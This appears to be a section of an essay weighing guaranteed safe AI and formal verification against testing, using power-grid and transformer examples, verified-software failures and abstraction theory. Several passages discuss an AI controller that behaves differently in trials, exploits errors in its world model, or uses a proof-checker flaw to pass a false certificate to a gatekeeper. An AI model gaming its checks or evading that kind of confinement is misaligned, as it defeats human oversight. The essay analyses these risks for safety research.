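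Ten researchers, including Ardis, Basili and Gerhart, called this a straw man in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They said that their field had never promised an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, and that many technical papers set out the limits of proof. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had promised such a guarantee. Hoare had indeed written that people could in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by "purely deductive reasoning". Once the researchers had rejected Hoare's claim, though, they and Fetzer disagreed little about the logic.

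Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out an exception to Fetzer's thesis. A specification can be logically equivalent to "true", so that every program satisfies it, and one line of logic then verifies a real program running on a real computer. Such a specification needs no model of the world because no possible event could violate it, but for the same reason it gives no protection. A bridging claim becomes necessary when a specification rules out events in the world, and the more it rules out, the more its proof depends on the model.

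In 1989 the logician Jon Barwise reviewed the quarrel for mathematicians in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He calls confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models the "Fallacy of Identification", and thinks Fetzer's opponents sometimes committed it. He also agrees that there is usually no way to prove that a model fits. But this is true of all applied mathematics, and people have good reasons to trust much of it. If programs have no special problem, a proof about a computer is as trustworthy as a calculation about a bridge, provided the evidence for the two models is equally good.

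Barwise's answer bears on whether the difficulty is equal, because the evidence for a model can be much stronger in one field than in another. When people have built something and understand it well, they can sometimes explain why the model fits. Barwise thought the models of computers were "in above average shape" for this reason. Elsewhere, people have to rely on the model's past predictions. A power grid has parts of both kinds, because it includes generators that engineers designed but also depends on the weather and on customers.

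### Whether testing avoids the problem

Ammann argues that any strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the real world, and that it isn't clear guaranteed safe AI needs more of them, or more contentious ones. Direct threat modelling is a good test of this reply. A list of things that could go wrong at Thule would also have been a model, written in English, and whoever wrote it could have left out the moon as easily as the designers did.

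Testing looks like a stronger alternative, because a test runs the real system. Smith observes that people accept programs mostly because the programs have worked in place for some time, and calls a proof "at best added insurance". A simulation can't replace such testing, since it only compares the program with the model again. At the Thule station, for example, a few days of real operation revealed a problem that nobody had put into any model and that deduction from the model could not have revealed. Fetzer likewise argued in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990) that formal proof should be one method among several, and that for something like radiation therapy people cannot know that a system works until they have tested it.

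Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, answered in the same discussion that nothing gives an absolute guarantee of a program's performance, and testing certainly doesn't. Tests show how a system behaved when someone tested it. To conclude anything about its behaviour at other times, people must assume that conditions will resemble those of the tests.

The operators have to rely heavily on that assumption because testing the grid controller directly would take decades. Suppose the limit on the risk of harm is one in ten thousand per evening, and they want to confirm it by running the controller on the real grid. If the true risk were exactly at the limit, the chance of seeing no harm in n evenings would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent only when n reaches about 30,000. The operators would need about 82 years without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that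 the risk was below the limit, and the grid would have changed by then. The calculation also assumes that evenings are independent and have the same conditions, which is not true during storms and heatwaves.

So testing also needs a bridging claim, that results from the test evenings will hold on later evenings. That claim would be harder to defend if an AI controller could tell a trial from normal operation.

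The reply about assumptions puts proof and testing on a similar footing, but it doesn't show that proof adds anything. A better argument for proof is that it complements testing. Johnson argued in 1990 that tests and prototypes are good at exposing bad specifications, while proofs are good at showing that the code matches the specification. For the ventilator, someone could run a hundred old batteries flat on a bench in a day and use the results to correct the model. A proof using the corrected model would then cover every combination of weather and demand, which no test of the whole grid could do.

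### Explicit assumptions, confined errors and shared models

A world model makes its assumptions explicit. The four-hour battery life is one of them, so an engineer who doubts it can look it up and order a test. Ammann contrasts this with Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on written principles, where it isn't entirely clear how the principles turn into behaviour. Smith had granted much of this forty years earlier. Attempting a proof forces people to set out their model completely, and Smith notes that they often find bugs by doing so, even bugs the finished proof wouldn't have identified.

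Omissions are harder to see. The Thule model would not have contained a line stating that there is no moon. Smith gives the example of a company that orders refrigerators from a supplier and tries to write a complete specification. It asks for a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a maximum power and a maximum price, but forgets to require that the refrigerator not throw things across the room when the door opens. The specification also allows a customer to put a working toaster inside and complain that the temperature is out of range. People reading a contract fill in such things from common sense, but a verifier has only what is written down. Writing a model out explicitly therefore helps with wrong numbers and equations much more than with missing ones.

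In another reply, a commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI argued in the discussion of Ammann's post that if engineers verify each component and each connection between components, any remaining error must lie between the world and the model or between the world and the specification. The commenter thought that the verification was straightforward engineering and that narrowing the remaining gaps was an easier conceptual problem than those elsewhere in AI safety.

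On the grid, confinement would help investigators after an accident. If they had a valid certificate, they could set aside the possibility that the controller had broken its specification inside the model. They would then examine the battery data, the definition of injury and the sensors. They would also have to check the rest of the trust base, including the proof checker, the compiler and the chips, so the commenter's two gaps are not quite the only places where the fault could lie.

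A mistake in the 1990 discussion shows a limit of confinement. Johnson had heard that patients died because a radiation machine emitted too much power after an operator mistyped a number. He proposed putting all control of the beam in one subroutine that would refuse any power above a fixed limit, which would be easy to verify. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits about the machine, the Therac-25, corrected him in the same discussion. The machine had released the correct radiation, but the filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient was not in place. Johnson's subroutine could have passed every proof and the patients would still have received the overdose, because it limited the power of the beam instead of the dose to the patient.

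The error in this case would have been where the commenter says errors must be. That would help anyone investigating afterwards, and a better specification that included the filter's position as a variable might have led a verifier to the fault in the code. But confining an error to one place does not make it smaller. The same commenter sees guaranteed safe AI as providing some of the layers in a defence where every layer has holes, and concedes that this makes "guaranteed" a misleading name.

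The remaining reply is that developers can share the cost, because Ammann expects a world model and a specification to serve many AI systems. If ten companies want to run controllers on the British grid, one well-tested model could support certificates for all ten and for their successors. Direct testing has to start again with each controller, because a good record for one is little evidence about another. De Millo and colleagues had argued that a verification might not transfer even to a program that differed by a single line. That matters less when a machine can search for the new certificate and the evidence about the grid, which is the expensive part, stays the same.

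Reusing a model also creates risks. Ten controllers certified against one model will share its assumption of a four-hour battery, and may all cause the same two-hour power cut on the same night. A new controller can also take the grid into conditions that the model's authors never checked. Suppose human operators have always kept large reserves, and the model's equations fit the data from those years. A controller trained to cut costs inside the model will run with smaller reserves wherever the model allows it. If the model is too optimistic about those conditions, training will tend to produce a controller that exploits the error. The data from the operators' years is then much weaker evidence that the model is safe to rely on.

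### When moving the gap is progress

Let p be the highest probability of harm that a certificate allows if the model is right, and let q be the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Even if every such error led to harm, the total probability of harm could be no more than

p + q

With p at one in ten thousand and q at one in a hundred, this comes to 1.01 per cent. A certificate a hundred times stronger would reduce it to about 1.0001 per cent. Once p is well below q, better proofs barely lower this figure, so the critics are right that the difficulty lies in the model, and the effort should go there.

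The proof was worth having if p + q is lower than the limit people could establish without it. By the same arithmetic as before, three hundred trouble-free evenings on the real grid would support a limit of about 1 per cent. The proof is therefore an improvement if people can bring q well below 1 per cent with reasonable effort, but the premise of equal difficulty implies that they never can.

The bridging claim looks easier to support than a direct claim about a new AI controller when evidence for the model comes from outside the system being certified. Such evidence exists for grid frequency and battery life. Physicists have tested the conservation of energy for nearly two centuries, grid engineers can estimate inertia from each past power-station trip, and battery makers can age their products in a laboratory. Evidence about a new controller starts to accumulate only once someone builds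 it. The bridging claim looks no easier to support for a system that talks to people all day, because the model would have to describe how people respond to that system, and nobody has older evidence about that.

Ammann accepts a limit of this kind. The approach suits fields with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic dynamics, such as grids and supply chains, and Ammann doesn't recommend it for building safe chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important, though the two arguments often come from different advocates. Ammann answers that secure infrastructure would itself reduce those dangers, because a hostile person or AI system would have less to attack. That is a reason to value proofs about grids, but evidence for a grid model still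 doesn't support a model of any other field.

The evidence also has to cover the conditions the new system will create. For the cost-cutting controller, this means either testing how the grid responds with small reserves or writing a specification that forbids small reserves until someone has done that test. The second option gives up some of the savings for a smaller q.

Finally, people have to keep acting as if q were not zero. Suppose a grid company reads a certificate that the frequency will stay above 49.2 Hz and sells the emergency batteries it had kept in case the frequency fell lower. The model is no more likely to be wrong than before, but if it is wrong, the company no longer has the batteries to limit the damage. The Titanic effect works through decisions like this one, which a stronger proof makes more tempting.

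## Where formally verified systems have failed

Engineers have been building verified software for long enough to test whether proof only moves the difficulty or also reduces it. If proof only moves the difficulty, verified systems should fail about as often as other systems, but in different places. If it also reduces the difficulty, the verified parts should withstand attack and fewer faults should remain overall.

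### HACMS and seL4

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the most direct test. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used formal methods to rebuild the software of several vehicles, and a "red team" of professional penetration testers tried to break in. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the red team first had six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every one. The team could take over a small quadcopter in flight and lock out its operator.

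The researchers then replaced the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code and proved three main properties. The code never misuses memory, which rules out many common attacks. The quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. Every valid message that reaches it eventually takes effect at the motors. The red team got another six weeks with the full source code and could not break in.

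In the harsher second round, the red team received administrator rights on one section of the onboard computer, which ran ordinary, unverified camera software. The team destroyed the camera software during a flight but could not get out of that section or disturb the flying. It had no more success against Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots.

The barrier between the sections was seL4, the microkernel that Ammann cites. It has about 10,000 lines of C code. Its developers needed some 11 person-years and 480,000 lines of proof to show that the code meets its specification. They also proved that it can keep sections apart.

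These proofs came with assumptions. HACMS excluded attacks that need physical access and assumed the hardware was correct. The property about valid messages covers only those that arrive, so jamming could still cut the operator off. The seL4 website lists what the kernel's proofs make assumptions about: assembly code, boot code, the machine interface, the hardware, and direct memory access, which lets devices write to memory without going through the processor. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, faults may remain in the low-level parts, which people review by hand. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, adds that the hardware must run within its operating conditions, so the proofs don't cover an overheated chip.

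The first round doesn't show how much the proofs contributed, because the researchers also added authentication, changed the processor and wrote the new code in safer languages. The second round is better evidence, because the attackers started inside the computer and the kernel's separation was what held them back. None of the theorems was about flying, so a quadcopter that obeyed every valid message could still hit a tree.

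### Faults at the edge of the proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each of which keeps copies of the same data consistent across several servers. The researchers looked for every bug they could find, whereas a red team can stop once it has found a way in. They read the code, tested the systems with duplicated network packets and failed disk operations, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

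"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of those could have let incorrect programs pass. The other two were in specifications. The study lasted more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, although mature unverified systems have many such bugs.

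Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the software ran in. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but it can return only part of one, which crashed the server. Verdi also erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between those two steps could lose data.

The specification bug in IronFleet was harder to notice because the program worked. Its servers carried out each request only once even if the network delivered it twice, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the safeguard off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. With the safeguard off, a payment application that relied on it could have paid someone twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition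 of correctness did not include the safeguard.

These results support the commenter who told Ammann's critics that verification confines errors. The faulty parts typically came to a few hundred lines of code. Once Fonseca and colleagues knew where to look, they built tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

Compilers allow a fairer comparison because the same tool can test verified and unverified ones. Fisher and colleagues describe how John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in C compilers. Some were in CompCert, whose author had proved that it translates programs correctly. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified front end and in its model of the hardware. All the other compilers also had bugs in their middle stages, but testing that used about six years of processor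 time found none in CompCert's.

### What the models left out

Testers could find the shim bugs by breaking the developers' assumptions. Two more famous failures involved things the modellers had not represented at all, like the moon at Thule.

In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Under WPA2, a device and an access point first exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. Twelve years earlier, researchers at Stanford had proved that the key stays secret and that each side knows who the other is.

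The attack leaves both properties intact. When the third message arrives, the device installs the key and starts numbering its packets from the beginning. It encrypts each packet using the key and the packet's number, so a number must never repeat under the same key. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third again. An attacker who blocks the fourth message can therefore make the device reinstall the key and restart the numbering. Two packets are then encrypted with the same key and number, and someone who can guess the contents of one can work out the other.

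The Stanford model covered the messages but not the installation of the key. Vanhoef noticed the problem while rereading source code for another paper. He wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. Cas Cremers and colleagues later built a model that includes installation and proved that the corrected protocol resists the attack.

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, is a failure of the hardware model. Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, and the official description of its instructions treats the discarded work as though it never happened. But the work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can detect those traces by timing later reads, and so learn secrets that the attacking program has no permission to read.

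A proof based on the official description cannot rule out this kind of leak, because the description includes neither a cache nor a clock. Trustworthy Systems states that seL4's proof abstracts away how caches behave, and System Knowledge's *seL4 verification* says the proof does not cover execution time or cache side channels. Spectre didn't make any theorem about seL4 false, but it showed that information could travel by a route missing from the model.

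Modellers can add the route once they know about it. *Granite* (2026) describes how engineers can write a contract of about 700 lines for part of the RISC-V instruction set, setting out what a processor may do and leak. They then prove that a processor design meets the contract. People no longer have to trust the design, but they still have to trust simplified models of the memory and the outside world.

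### Flaws found in 2026

There were few verified systems to learn from when developers needed 11 person-years to verify a small kernel, but AI systems have changed that. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years. AI systems are also good at attacking verified code, so new proofs face harder tests than old ones did.

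Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a file compression program, in the programming language and proof assistant Lean. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. The other theorems matter too, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this one. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a test in which a Claude agent attacked the code with the theorems and documentation removed. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory faults in the program's own code. It did find a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on, and a way to crash lean-zip through its archive reader, which nobody had verified.

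Another flaw in Lean affected proofs directly. Lean can evaluate a function from its logical definition or, for speed, by running compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a text-handling function for which the two methods gave different answers when the input was extremely large. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, and the security firm used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, was not at fault. The false proof used an option that makes Lean trust the compiler as well as the kernel, and Lean shows this when a user checks what a proof depends on.

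That case matters because the gatekeeper relies on its checker to reject wrong certificates. A powerful search could find a flaw in the checker, and a certificate that exploited it would pass. The Lean flaw was fairly easy to guard against, since a gatekeeper could refuse any proof that used the option, but a flaw in the kernel would be much more serious.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, and the related library hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the formal specifications and proofs.

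One of the four is simple enough to check by hand. The library implements a standard for agreeing on secret keys, which requires the program to expand compressed numbers by multiplying by 3,329, dividing by a power of two and rounding. To round correctly, it should add half the divisor before dividing. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports that the specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329, rounded down, and is correct only for compression. Under this specification, a compressed zero could expand to 832 instead of 0. The program used the right number, so an attempt to prove that it matched the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake, but the build settings made the prover accept that part without checking it. The same kind of setting kept the prover from catching a false lemma that 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit.

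Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, an auditing firm in a public dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can repeat the arithmetic. Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen had written in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that nobody had yet found bugs in the library's verified code. He also described the record of HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in its specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which has 1,800 lines, compared with 245,000 lines of verified source. Kobeissi and Cryspen agree that most faults lie outside the verified code.

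AI can help find faulty specifications as well as faulty code. For Vero, a benchmark of 43 software projects, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) let AI agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method can't expose a specification that requires too little, such as IronFleet's, because correct programs satisfy it. To find such weak specifications, Fonseca and colleagues proposed deliberately breaking the program and checking whether it still passes verification.

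Neither method helps when the designers are mistaken about what to trust. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that if they write the mistake into the specification, the prover will confirm that the program follows that specification. The article also warns that an organisation facing a failed proof before a release may weaken the specification until the proof succeeds, and recommends reviewing such changes as carefully as changes to code.

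### What engineers proved about Perseverance

Dickson's Mars lander example concerns a physical outcome, and its details support the argument better than Dickson's account of them. Dickson wrote that a tool called PropCheck had guaranteed the lander's onboard software. According to the article Dickson cites, Hupcey and Campbell's *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars*, engineers used the tool on the logic of one programmable chip in the navigation system. During the descent, the chip processed camera images for comparison with stored pictures of the crater, while software on a separate processor estimated the lander's position. PropCheck searched for design errors in the chip over all legal inputs. It did not check the flight software, and the proof established far less than the article's title claims.

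Engineers' confidence in the landing system came from testing. JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021) describes rigorous tests on Earth, and SciTechDaily mentions 2014 flights on a test rocket that takes off and lands vertically.

Dickson also says that about half of all Mars missions failed and that software and programming accounted for about 20 per cent of the risk. The source, *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2021), counts 33 successes and 33 failures among probes launched since 1960. Its table of 35 lost craft lists three under software and three under programming, which together make 17 per cent, so Dickson's figure is only a little high. The paper's text attributes 9 per cent of failures to software and programming, but that is the share of each category alone.

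Proofs about onboard code would have prevented fewer losses than that. The programming group includes wrong commands sent from Earth. Mars Climate Orbiter, in the software group, went off course because ground software used pounds of force where the spacecraft used newtons, as Universe Magazine's *Space bugs* explains. For Mars Polar Lander, Dr. Dobb's reports that NASA's review board thought the most likely cause was the descent engine shutting down too early. The computer had probably registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as touchdown. Code free of internal faults could have made the same error. A verifier would have needed a model in which unfolding legs can trigger the touchdown sensors to catch it.

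### Why software is the easier case

In all these cases the faults lay outside what the properly checked proofs covered, and the verified parts were more reliable than comparable unverified ones. This is good evidence that proof narrows the gap between model and reality in software, but much weaker evidence that it would do so for power grids or patients, which lack several of software's advantages.

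Barwise's point about things people have built applies strongly to computers, because manufacturers discard chips that don't match the design. Developers can also list the relatively few points where a verified program interacts with its surroundings, such as calls to the operating system. The grid model has many more such points, including every cable, battery and household.

Software is also easier to test than a power grid. The attack on lean-zip completed 105 million runs in about 19 hours, whereas a grid controller can be tested under evening conditions only once a day. Testers can duplicate a network packet on demand, but they can't trip Britain's power stations as an experiment. A correction to a program also applies to every copy, while a figure that is correct for one old battery may be wrong for the next.

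Finally, the properties in this record are unusually easy to state. Whether a program misuses memory, for example, has an exact answer that doesn't depend on anyone's view of harm. Safeguarded AI's later move towards cybersecurity brings it to similar problems, but success there would not show that people can formally specify what counts as injury.

Physical models do have the advantage that many physical quantities change gradually, whereas a single wrong bit can ruin a program. An engineer who isn't sure whether a battery lasts ninety minutes or two hours can allow for the uncertainty by assuming sixty minutes.

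## Over-approximation: models that are true without being exact

The sixty-minute estimate for the battery is deliberately inexact. It gives only a minimum, so it can be true even if nobody knows how long the battery really lasts. Ammann's main technical reply to the critics applies the same idea to whole world models.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* starts from the distinction in formal methods between sound and complete models. A model is *sound* if everything it implies about the real system is true, and *complete* if it implies every truth about the system. No model of a power grid will ever be complete, but Ammann argues that a safety guarantee mainly needs soundness. If a model implies that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, the guarantee holds whether the temperature reaches 20 degrees or 49.

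Ammann wants the model to be an *over-approximation*, which means it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and usually others that it can't. A proof about all the model's behaviours therefore covers all the real ones.

### A transformer that stays within its limit

Suppose an AI controller manages the load on one of the grid's transformers. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which the transformer's temperature differs from normal after t minutes. The model is:

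x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + d(t)

Left alone, the deviation shrinks by a tenth every minute. The term d(t) stands for everything else that heats or cools the transformer, such as sunshine or a jump in demand. The model limits the size of d(t) to at most 1 but doesn't predict its value. The transformer starts at x = 0, and a deviation of more than 12 degrees would damage it.

If the deviation is at most 10 degrees now, a minute later it is at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 degrees. It starts at 0, so it never exceeds 10, and the limit of 12 is safe. The argument also yields a barrier certificate. Let B be the amount by which the deviation exceeds 10, or zero if it doesn't. B is zero at the start and above zero in every unsafe state. It never increases, because any deviation above 10 shrinks by more than 1 degree a minute before the disturbance is added, and the disturbance adds at most 1 degree.

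This proof covers every possible sequence of disturbances without simulating any of them. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter objected that nobody can usefully calculate the behaviour of complex systems far into the future, since even the motion of three bodies attracting one another is hard to predict. Omohundro answered that simulation is only one way to prove things. For example, a weight on an ideal spring keeps the same total energy, so we can prove a limit on how far it swings without calculating its path. The commenter doubted that such a simple argument exists for complex systems built from neural networks.

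### Nondeterminism and imprecise probability

The transformer model is *nondeterministic*, meaning it allows a set of next states without assigning them probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that "nondeterministic" does not mean "probabilistic". Nondeterminism is a way to represent Knightian uncertainty in a model.

An ordinary probabilistic model could treat each d(t) as an independent random draw, with every value between −1 and 1 equally likely. The deviation would then have a standard deviation of about 1.3 degrees, and an hour in which the weather added a full degree every minute would be practically impossible. But a real heatwave might do exactly that and push the deviation to 9.98 degrees. The nondeterministic model covers the heatwave because it does not restrict how disturbances at different times are related.

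*Imprecise probability* lies between the two. A modeller may know that a cooling fan fails on 1 to 3 per cent of hot days but be unable to defend a single figure. The model then includes every probability in that range, and the verifier uses the worst one. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a world model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the sensor readings. The model is an ordinary probabilistic one if the set has only one member, and purely nondeterministic if it contains every distribution over particular outcomes.

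### The condition for a sound abstraction

A simple model can over-approximate a more detailed one. Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition for this in one line:

f ⨟ a ⪯ a ⨟ g

Here f is the detailed dynamics, which takes each detailed state to a probability distribution over the next one. The simple model has its own smaller set of states and its own dynamics, g. The relation a links each detailed state to the simple states that represent it. The sign ⨟ means "and then", and ⪯ means roughly that the right-hand side allows everything the left-hand side allows. So taking a step in the detailed system and then simplifying the result must give an outcome that the simple model allows when one simplifies first and then takes a step.

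Suppose the simple model of the transformer records only which one-degree band the size of the deviation falls in. Band 10 covers everything above 9 and up to 10. If disturbances stay within 1, the next deviation from band 10 is above 7.1 and at most 10, so g has to allow bands 8, 9 and 10. For example, a transformer with a deviation of 9.5 degrees moves to between 7.55 and 9.55, which is within those bands. If disturbances can reach 1.5, it can move to 10.05 degrees, which is in band 11. The condition then fails, because g doesn't allow a move from band 10 to band 11.

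An abstraction can meet the condition and still be too coarse to be useful. With seven-degree bands, the second band runs from 7 to 14 degrees. The transformer's deviation can enter this band, since 0.9 × 7 + 1 is 7.3, but can't rise above it, since 0.9 × 14 + 1 is 13.6. The coarse model therefore proves that the deviation stays within 14 degrees, which is true but doesn't establish the limit of 12.

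The condition compares two mathematical objects, so a proof can only relate one model to another. Nobody can write down the f of the actual transformer. At Level 4 of the scale for world models, f comes from physics, and commenters on Dickson's essay disagreed about how much that would help. One argued that physicists know which approximations lead from quantum theory to fluid and solid mechanics, and what each leaves out. Another replied that engineers mostly rely on measurements at that higher level, and overbuild so that effects they can't model won't matter.

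The position paper requires less than Ammann's reply might suggest. Its definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the world model to cover all relevant effects, but to over-approximate them only "if feasible". Ammann's own example of a good abstraction isn't a proven over-approximation. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, where the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hardest to model. Three extra springs represented this contact well enough for the robot to beat most human players. Ammann notes that nobody has certified a limit on this abstraction's error, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful, but provides little evidence about whether they can also be sound.

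### When the disturbances are larger than the model allows

Suppose the modellers measured disturbances in a mild year, and disturbances reach 1.5 degrees in a hot year. If every disturbance adds 1.5 degrees, the deviation after t minutes is 15 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ). It passes 12 in the sixteenth minute and approaches 15. The proof that the deviation never exceeds 10 is still valid, and a proof checker would accept the certificate, but the premise about the size of the disturbances is false.

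The modellers can make the premise true again by widening the bound to 1.5. The lowest limit they can then prove is 15, so they can't use the model to determine whether the transformer will stay below 12.

A bound of D on the disturbances supports a limit of 10 × D on the deviation. The modellers need a bound that is large enough to be true but no larger than 1.2. Critics can challenge either requirement. No proof can establish that disturbances stay below D, because that depends on weather and demand, so the modellers still need a bridging claim, now about D. For the systems people worry about most, such as pathogens or human behaviour, the smallest true bound may be too large to prove anything useful.

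Hatfield-Dodds dismissed the idea of meeting both requirements at once as "risible" but gave no argument in that comment, and asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* does offer a reason, arguing that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. A modeller can widen the range of a known disturbance but cannot do this for one that nobody has thought of. The transformer shows that sound and useful models exist for simple systems, so the disagreement is about how complex a system can become before no such model exists.

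In 2023, Dalrymple answered a commenter who doubted that anyone could check a model with as many states as a world model would have. The commenter argued that the checker would either run out of time before examining every state or depend on how someone had grouped the states. Dalrymple replied that a checker can establish sound bounds on probabilities in finite time, even for a model with infinitely many states. He said the bounds might be too loose to justify confidence in the controller, but the controller would then stay confined. He called that failure "a flop rather than a foom". "Foom" is slang for a runaway AI takeoff.

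This answer works for the widened transformer model. Nobody can produce a certificate for the limit of 12, so the gatekeeper keeps the controller in simulation, which is right because the real deviation could approach 15. The answer doesn't help with the original model, where the bound of 1 is false but a certificate exists, so the gatekeeper lets the controller through. A loose bound can also lead to a false one, because a company that has paid for a controller and can't get it certified at 1.5 has a motive to re-examine the data from the hot year and decide that the true maximum was 1.2. Or the company may give up on certificates and run an unverified controller.

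In a reply under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson doubts that weaker guarantees would save much work, arguing that 50 per cent confidence that an AI system won't escape human control would need almost as detailed a model as nearly 100 per cent. The transformer is different, because a cruder estimate of the disturbances still gives a limit, though a cruder one. But the transformer already has a simple, accurate equation for everything except the disturbances, and nobody has such an equation for an AI system trying to escape.

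### Interval Markov decision processes

Modellers can sometimes avoid choosing between a false bound and a useless one by putting more of what they know into the model. Suppose that, whatever happened in earlier minutes, the chance of a disturbance above 1 in the next minute is at most one in a thousand, and that no disturbance exceeds 1.5.

An *interval Markov decision process*, the technique Dalrymple pointed the commenter to, can express this. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the controller chooses an action and the model gives the exact probability of each possible next state. The interval version gives only a minimum and maximum for each probability. The verifier then looks for the worst case among all combinations of probabilities that fit these ranges and add up to one.

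Three states are enough for the transformer under a fixed controller. It is "normal" up to 10 degrees, "warm" above 10 and up to 12, and "failed" above 12.

| From | Probability of normal next | Probability of warm next | Probability of failed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.999 to 1 | 0 to 0.001 | 0 |
| Warm | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.001 |

A large disturbance can raise a normal transformer to at most 10.5 degrees, which makes it warm but doesn't make it fail. A warm transformer can reach 11.8 degrees after an ordinary disturbance and 12.3 after a large one. The model doesn't specify whether a warm transformer ever cools down, so in the worst case it stays warm until a second large disturbance makes it fail. The model's bound on the chance of failure in 1,000 minutes is therefore 26 per cent, the highest possible chance of two or more large disturbances in that time.

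That bound is sound but extremely loose. Any excess over 10 degrees shrinks by a tenth each minute, and a large disturbance adds at most half a degree to it. The temperature therefore needs at least five large disturbances in quick succession to rise from 10 degrees to above 12. With narrow enough bands, the verifier's bound would reflect this and fall below one in a hundred billion. Both calculations use the same assumptions about the world, and the coarse model's bound is looser only because that model discards information about the temperature.

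So more computation can remove some of the looseness. A single temperature with a thousand bands is easy to handle, but a hundred temperatures with three bands each have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. Dalrymple didn't expect existing model checkers to scale well, but he hoped AI systems would find cleverer proofs and modellers could build large models from parts.

Bounds also loosen when a verifier doesn't record how quantities are related. If it records only that x lies between 0 and 1, it can only bound x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. This looseness can build up over a long calculation. Large neural networks involve very long calculations, and Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk that even one with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that the approach is meant to provide guarantees about the world model,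 which would contain small networks at most.

The very small bound for the transformer also depends on the stated ranges holding "whatever happened in earlier minutes". In a heatwave, one large disturbance makes the next more likely. If the chance rises to one in two once a heatwave has begun, the chance of four more in a row is one in sixteen. The stated ranges would then be false, even if large disturbances made up only one in a thousand over the whole year.

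### Initial conditions

Dickson argues that a prover would also need accurate data about initial conditions, the state of everything relevant at the start. Collecting such data can be the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. If a guarantee about harm to people required a complete physical description of them, nobody would obtain such a guarantee soon.

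Ammann replies that knowing the full initial conditions would be critical only if the model had to make exact predictions. To show that a variable stays below some value, a rough idea of where it starts may be enough. It is enough for the transformer, where the proof works for any starting deviation up to 10. Even if the thermometer is so poor that the operators know only that the deviation is at most 12, it will be at most 11.8 a minute later and stay below 12 from then on. The starting point's influence shrinks by a tenth every minute.

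In other systems, that influence grows. Suppose the rule were x(t+1) = 2 x(t), with no disturbances. An error of a thousandth of a degree in the starting temperature would grow to more than 16 degrees after 14 minutes. A model that included every starting point within the error would remain sound, but by then it could not establish a limit of 12. Ammann's reply therefore works where the system, or a controller acting on it, keeps correcting deviations. Dickson's objection still holds for guarantees about the distant future if small differences grow and nothing corrects them.

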